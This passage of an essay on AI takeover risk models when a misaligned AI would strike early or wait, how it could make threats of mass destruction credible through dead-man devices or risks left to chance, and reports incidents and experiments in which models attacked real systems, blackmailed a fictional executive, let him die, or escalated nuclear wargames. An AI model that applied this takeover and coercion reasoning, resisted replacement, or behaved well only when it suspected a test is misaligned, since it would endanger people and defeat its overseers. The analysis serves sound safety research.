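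All these pressures to strike early depend on the AI caring strongly about keeping its present goals. People's goals change a lot between 20 and 50, yet hardly anyone tries to seize power at 20 to prevent that. An AI with loose or shifting goals may likewise see no urgent need to avoid retraining. Such an AI would probably also care less about controlling the distant future, so the AIs under the most pressure to strike early are likely to be the ones that want power most.

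### Two chances to strike

An invented model with two periods makes the trade-off clearer. An AI can attempt a takeover now, with a chance of success p₁, or wait and attempt it later, with a chance p₂. Between the two periods it loses its opportunity with chance h, because people retrain it, for example, or a rival wins. Suppose that failure is worth nothing, that losing the opportunity is worth nothing, and that success is worth the same at either time. Waiting is then better when

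(1 − h) × p₂ > p₁

which is the same as

h < 1 − p₁ / p₂

The right-hand side of the second line is the break-even risk. If the AI's risk of losing its opportunity is higher than that, the AI should strike now.

| Chance now | Chance later | Break-even risk of losing the opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 17% |

An AI that expects to become much more powerful should wait even if it faces a very high risk of retraining or replacement. An AI that has nearly stopped improving should strike now unless that risk is quite low. Even the 92 percent threshold in the top row could be exceeded in practice. If developers replaced all but one in 20 models within a year, h would be 95 percent. The AI would then have a 3 percent chance of success if it waited a year and a 5 percent chance if it struck now.

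The result changes if failure is worse for the AI than losing its opportunity. Suppose success is worth 100, failure −20, and losing the opportunity 0. An attempt now is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20, or −14, so the AI won't strike now, however likely it is to lose the opportunity by waiting. But if being retrained is also worth −20 to the AI, the break-even risk goes back to 92 percent. A developer that stored its old models, and might run them again, would therefore give them something to lose by attacking. A model that expected its developer to delete it anyway would have much less to lose. This is Carlsmith's failure aversion again, but here it depends on how much worse failure is than doing nothing.

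Replacement also matters less if the successor wants nearly the same things. In the bottom row of the table, if h is 50 percent, waiting gives the AI a 3 percent chance of winning and striking now gives it 5 percent, so it should strike. But if the AI values its successor's victory 80 percent as much as its own, and the successor would also have a 6 percent chance, the value of waiting rises by 2.4 points to 5.4, and the AI should wait. Agent-4 dealt with the risk of replacement this way when it designed Agent-5.

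The same inequality applies to a human destroyer, and the simple version fits him better than it fits most AIs, because he puts no value on a failed attempt or on a long life in which he never tries. Waiting is risky for him because he may get caught. Suppose that better technology would raise his chance of success from 5 to 60 percent, but that he has a 5 percent chance of getting caught each month. His chance of staying free for two years is 29 percent, so waiting that long gives him an overall chance of success of about 18 percent, compared with 5 percent if he strikes now. Over five years, his chance of staying free falls to about 5 percent, and his overall chance of success falls below 3 percent.

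Aum Shinrikyo's leaders expected a police raid in 1995, so they ordered the attack on the Tokyo subway earlier than they otherwise would have. The cult had to make the sarin in a hurry and it was impure, which is one reason the attack didn't kill many more people.

A human bent on destruction gets older, can't copy himself and usually depends on people who might talk. But nobody can rewrite his goals overnight, though they may change slowly. Someone who wanted the world to end during a psychotic episode or after a bereavement may recover, in which case delay helps everyone else. Delay could also help with an AI if its developer used the time to find out what it wanted, but otherwise it mostly helps the AI.

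### How capable models behaved in 2026

The model assumes that an AI compares its chances of success now and later, and acts on the result. One view is that any AI with a real chance of taking over, say above 5 percent, would be rational enough to make this comparison and act on it. Another is that an AI might be excellent at predicting the world and still be careless about its own future, because nothing in its training required it to plan years ahead. Some AIs would then attack too early and others would wait too long.

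In 2026 several models went beyond their instructions and broke into real computer systems. Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, much like the test o1 took in 2024. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run.

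Mythos 5 behaved worst. It put a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

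Two of the other models responded more to what they learned. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. In replays, it attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the systems were real, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most of the replays.

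On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

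In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation to see what would have stopped the model. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the system sometimes replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times with each number of clarifications.

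With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. Yet about four were enough for it to say more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

This doesn't look like part of a patient plan for power, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over would have had good reason to behave well in a routine test. Mythos 5 risked exposure and retraining for only a hidden piece of data. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably motivated by finishing the task, though they say this is hard to establish. They call its conduct motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always supported the conclusion that it could continue. For instance, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign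 that the maintainer was fictional, although many real programmers use them.

In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other AIs. The harm was a means of completing an exercise or a side effect of it, and there was no sign of a wish to destroy. Less reassuringly, when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answers. An AI waiting to strike would need to adjust its answers to its audience in this way, but a model could also pick up the habit without any plan.

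AISI's researchers then tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the behavior was more common. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for the main reason.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
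| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it held back mainly because of practical obstacles. For example, a model might be unable to create an account it needs. GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier, so its score is less comforting than it looks.

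Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing a test. (GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason, because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.) A patient misaligned AI would also behave well in any test it recognized, so the newer models' lower rates are encouraging about recklessness but provide little evidence about whether they would wait for a better opportunity to strike.

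For the same reason, the lack of long-term plans in these incidents doesn't show that no model has one. The incidents also provide little evidence of how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of taking over, because none of these models was close to having one. They do show that capable models can take harmful actions when a careful planner with long-term goals would have held back. Such an AI could launch a dangerous attack because a task seemed to require it, long before it had the power to survive the consequences.

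### What early failures would cost and teach

Nobody died in the 2026 incidents, but a failed takeover could be much worse. An AI that released a pathogen to paralyze governments might kill tens of millions of people before the governments regained control and the takeover failed. An attack on power grids or hospitals could also kill many people without bringing the AI any closer to taking control.

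Such failures make people safer only if people learn enough from them. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten AIs attempt a takeover in turn, each with a 5 percent chance of success. If people learn nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, that chance stays below 10 percent however many AIs try. A single AI that waited until its chance was 60 percent, with a 50 percent risk of losing its opportunity first, would have a 30 percent chance overall. Here, the early attempts are less dangerous than the well-prepared one if people learn quickly, but more dangerous if they learn nothing.

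In 2026, AISI responded by no longer giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and began testing its models on an exercise with no permitted solution. But its tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

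Anthropic also misread the evidence at first. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September after a closer look. In a trial, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's arguments for being in a simulation.

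A failed attack by one AI could even help another that had stayed hidden. After a frightening attack, governments might stop companies from building new models but let them keep the ones that seemed safe. A patient misaligned AI among these would face fewer rivals and less risk of replacement, so it could wait longer. It would even have a reason to provoke another AI into a clumsy attack. Developers who train their models only against the mistakes they have caught could similarly teach a misaligned model to hold back until it was likely to succeed.

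## Whether an AI would threaten mass destruction instead of carrying it out

An AI with a weapon that could kill billions of people might gain more by threatening to use it than by using it. If governments believed that shutting the AI down would set off a plague, they might leave it running, and it would keep the workers and factories it would lose in a plague. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists both extortion and attack as possible uses for weapons designed by a misaligned AI. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) describes a scenario in which a superintelligence acquires the ability to destroy humanity as a deterrent, much as nuclear powers deter one another.

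A threat of mass destruction puts people in danger for as long as it lasts, even if it works and nobody is killed. An AI that preferred threats to attacks could therefore still cause a catastrophe it didn't want.

### Why a destroyer has nothing to sell

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, in which an army takes what it wants, from coercion, in which it makes somebody hand it over. Early in his career, Genghis Khan followed the Mongol rule that the victors were safe only if the defeated were dead. Later he forced captives, who were useful to him only while they were alive, to march in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would first have to kill women, children and old men from their own side.

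Coercion requires that the victim lose less by complying than by suffering the harm, and that the coercer care more about getting compliance than about doing the harm. An AI that wants to stay switched on can meet the second condition, as can the extortionist in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who needs a working world to spend his ransom in. Someone who wants mass destruction for its own sake can't, because he could only offer to leave people alive, which is what he wants to prevent.

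A destroyer could still pretend to be an extortionist. He might demand money and time, then use both to get a better weapon. A demand is therefore weak evidence that someone threatens destruction only as a means, and governments that suspect a trick have less reason to pay.

Coercion can also get things that brute force can't. Schelling's example is a police officer who can knock a man out but then has to carry him to jail, whereas a painful hold makes the man walk there himself. Similarly, an AI that still needed tens of millions of workers couldn't get a chip factory running by killing the engineers. Once robots could do all the work, the AI would have much less to demand from anyone. This reason for preferring threats to extermination would fade as the AI became self-sufficient, which is also when it could survive without people.

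### How to make a threat believable

Suppose an AI threatens to release a pathogen unless a government gives it a data center, and the government refuses. Releasing the pathogen now won't get the AI its data center and may kill people it needs. The government can foresee this, so it may decide that the AI is bluffing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treats this as the central difficulty with such threats: the threatener doesn't want to carry them out, before or after a refusal.

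His solution is commitment, which means arranging things so that you would have to carry out the threat, or would want to. A man who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off doesn't have to convince anyone that he is brave enough to detonate them himself. People can also stake their reputation on a threat, hand the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying it out, or pretend to want revenge so badly that they would accept any harm to themselves.

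An AI could use some of these methods more thoroughly than a person could. It could build a device that releases the pathogen unless it keeps receiving a signal, or give itself the desire for retribution that Shulman described. But if nobody can undo a commitment, the AI can't back out if it has misjudged its target. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed, both sides want to escape it but may be unable to agree on how.

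A less drastic method is what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, he no longer has to prove that he would choose to drown, because the boat might tip over without his choosing it.

An AI might threaten mass destruction by disrupting a country's missile-warning system until the government met its demands. It wouldn't have to decide to start a nuclear war, since frightened officers might start one by mistake. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, not as a cliff edge where somebody can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

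### How a reluctant attacker can still cause a catastrophe

Here is another invented example. An AI makes a demand that is worth 50 to it and backs it with a threat that would cost it 100 to carry out. The target gives in with chance q. If the target refuses, the attack happens with chance r, either because the AI goes through with it or because events get out of control. The AI's expected gain is

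50q − 100(1 − q)r

If q is 80 percent and r is 50 percent, the AI gains 40 on average from compliance and loses 10 from attacks, a net gain of 30, so the threat is worth making. But the chance of catastrophe per threat is 20 percent times 50 percent, or 10 percent. If the AI makes ten independent threats, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The AI dislikes all of these attacks. Someone who wanted destruction for its own sake would count the second term as a gain, and would hope that his demands were refused.

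Lowering r makes each refusal safer, but it may also make the target less likely to give in. The compliance rates in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the two can trade off:

| Type of threat | Target gives in (q) | Attack follows refusal (r) | Expected gain | Catastrophe per threat | Catastrophe in ten threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm commitment | 90% | 100% | 35 | 10% | 65% |
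| Uncertain commitment | 80% | 50% | 30 | 10% | 65% |
| Small risk left to chance | 60% | 5% | 28 | 2% | 18% |
| Bluff that few believe | 10% | 0% | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Threatening the small risk would gain the AI almost as much as the firm commitment, and each threat would be much less dangerous for everyone. But the small risk is also easier to repeat, and after about 52 such threats the chance of catastrophe would again reach 65 percent. A run of successes shouldn't reassure anybody much. Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe.

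Real threats wouldn't be independent of each other. A government that gives in once may invite another demand, and may use the time to build defenses or find the AI's computers.

How much the AI would lose by carrying out the threat matters too. If it couldn't survive without people, it might lose 1,000 from human extinction instead of 100. At the original values of q and r, its expected gain would be −60, so it would do better to make no threat or to threaten something smaller. Schelling notes that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Few governments would believe that an AI was ready to cause human extinction if it needed people to maintain it, but they might well believe a threat against one city.

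### What makes threats hard for an AI

An AI that makes a threat gives up the advantage of looking harmless. The patient AI in *AI 2027* gained power because officials trusted it, and a single extortion note would have ended that trust. An AI could send the note anonymously or pose as a terrorist group, but some demands would reveal who was behind them. For example, a demand that a company not replace a particular model would point to an AI, because few terrorists care about that.

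An AI that threatens mass destruction also has to prove that it can carry out the threat. Revealing a weapon's design may help people defend against it. In the bargaining model of war, the same problem stops states from proving their strength. A demonstration is more convincing, but it does some of the threatened harm. An AI could black out one town to show that it could black out a country, but it couldn't safely demonstrate a very contagious disease this way, because the disease could spread beyond the town.

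The target's natural response is to switch the AI off before it can act. That prospect strongly deters a model running in one company's data center, but is a much weaker deterrent for an AI that has escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that once an uncontrolled AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. An AI that hadn't escaped could protect itself with a device that attacks if the AI goes offline, but a power cut or a broken cable might also set off the attack.

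Finally, people need a reason to think that giving in will help. Every threat includes a promise, because "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't get shot if he stops. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make someone act. Promises are easier to believe in deterrence, since each day without an attack confirms them. When the demand is for action, the target has a harder time knowing how much is enough and whether another demand will follow. Such a demand also needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever.

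An AI that only wanted people to leave it alone would find it easier to get what it wanted by threats than one that wanted a country's factories. Even so, it couldn't easily prove that it had destroyed every copy of a weapon's design, just as a blackmailer can't easily prove that no copies of his photographs remain.

Governments can make threats less attractive by committing themselves first. Schelling suggested, not very seriously, that a law confining the friends and relatives of kidnap victims would make ransom unprofitable, because the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with. A law that stopped officials from handing over computing power under threat would follow the same logic. But it has to exist before the AI commits itself to attacking if refused, because disaster is certain once both the refusal and the attack are automatic.

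### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether language models would protect themselves with a threat, though one far smaller than mass destruction. In the main scenario of its paper *Agentic Misalignment*, the model manages email for a fictional company and has instructions to promote American interests. It reads that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Other emails show that he is having an affair. The researchers never told the model to blackmail him, but they ruled out the alternatives. For example, colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board in time.

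They ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's aims, so the only conflict was over the replacement itself. In a third, which the researchers call extremely contrived, Johnson is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services and let him die. The table gives results for eight of the models:

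| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict | Blackmail, replacement only | Canceled the emergency call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

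A commentary by LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, calls the blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" and cites a range of 79 to 96 percent, but that range covers only five models. GPT-4o blackmailed Johnson in 15 percent of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10 percent and Qwen3-235B in 9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him at first, but did so in 12 percent of runs after the researchers changed the prompt slightly.

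When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the planned replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, even after finding a secret it could have used. This supports the view that the models used blackmail as a means to an end, as does most of their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.6, for instance, listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks, then chose a veiled threat. But the blackmail in the second version of the scenario is harder to explain as a way to serve an assigned goal. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

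Some models revealed the secret without making a threat. In one run, Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about the affair, hoping that the crisis would distract him from the replacement. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company about it in order to ruin his credibility. Both models used what Schelling called brute force, on a small scale, and gave up their leverage because they could no longer threaten to reveal the secret.

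The server-room scenario makes the models' use of threats less reassuring. Five of the eight models in the table canceled the emergency call more often than not, and DeepSeek-R1 did this more often than it blackmailed. But no scenario let a model choose between threatening Johnson and killing him. The results therefore show that many models would do either when they had no other way to succeed, but not which they would prefer.

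Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial. They forced a choice between failure and harm, and they placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that a model might have inferred it was meant to use one against the other. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts until two of Anthropic's own models misbehaved. Real assistants can usually complain, ask someone else or do nothing, and Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

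Role-play is another possible explanation, as Gupta and colleagues argue about such research in general. A computer that blackmails the man who wants to unplug it is a familiar kind of story. Anthropic tried to check this by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. That counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognize that the situation is staged, but it isn't conclusive, because a role-playing model might also describe the story as real.

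A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. Later training seems to have done better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem. A follow-up study on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it also found agents in other simulated jobs altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabeling transcripts. A developer can apparently train a model out of a well-known kind of blackmail more easily than out of every dishonest way to reach a goal.

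### Nuclear crises played by language models

Simulated nuclear crises come closer to threats of mass destruction. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Those models are now old, and the conflicts gave them little chance to build a reputation or learn from an opponent.

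In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time. Each announced an intended action and then privately chose one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model.

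At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 percent of the games. This table shows how often each model reached each level:

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models' behavior partly fits the idea that an agent with limited aims would rather threaten total destruction than cause it. They pursued territory and status, and they threatened strategic strikes much more often than they launched them. Claude never launched one. But the models readily used smaller nuclear weapons.

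Their threats also usually failed. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves after which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 percent of these moves, and after 18 percent of those that involved battlefield use. No model ever chose even the smallest concession. If q were 25 percent in the invented example, with r still at 50 percent, each threat would lose the AI 25 on average, and a careful AI would stop making threats, but these models didn't. Their opponents were other models, however, and human leaders might give in more readily.

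Models reached all-out war three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the accident rule turned both into full-scale war. Schelling described this danger, in which someone making a threat means to stop just short of disaster but slips. Payne set how often accidents happened, so we can't use the games to estimate how likely a real slip would be. The third time, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

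Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In games with no time limit, it used battlefield nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a model that seems restrained in an open-ended test could behave very differently when it faces losing everything at a fixed hour, as the email assistant did in Anthropic's scenario.

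Payne also argues that believable threats can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side believed the other's threats, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides found each other just as credible, and the game lasted all 40 turns without nuclear use. Each model played itself only once, and the difference may have more to do with the models than with credibility.

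The games have the same weakness as the blackmail tests, because the models were playing scripted roles. One leader was described as having a taste for risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. The models had also learned from decades of Cold War writing in which strategists discuss nuclear weapons as bargaining tools. An AI making threats to protect its own existence would have learned from the same writing, even though nobody had given it a role to play.
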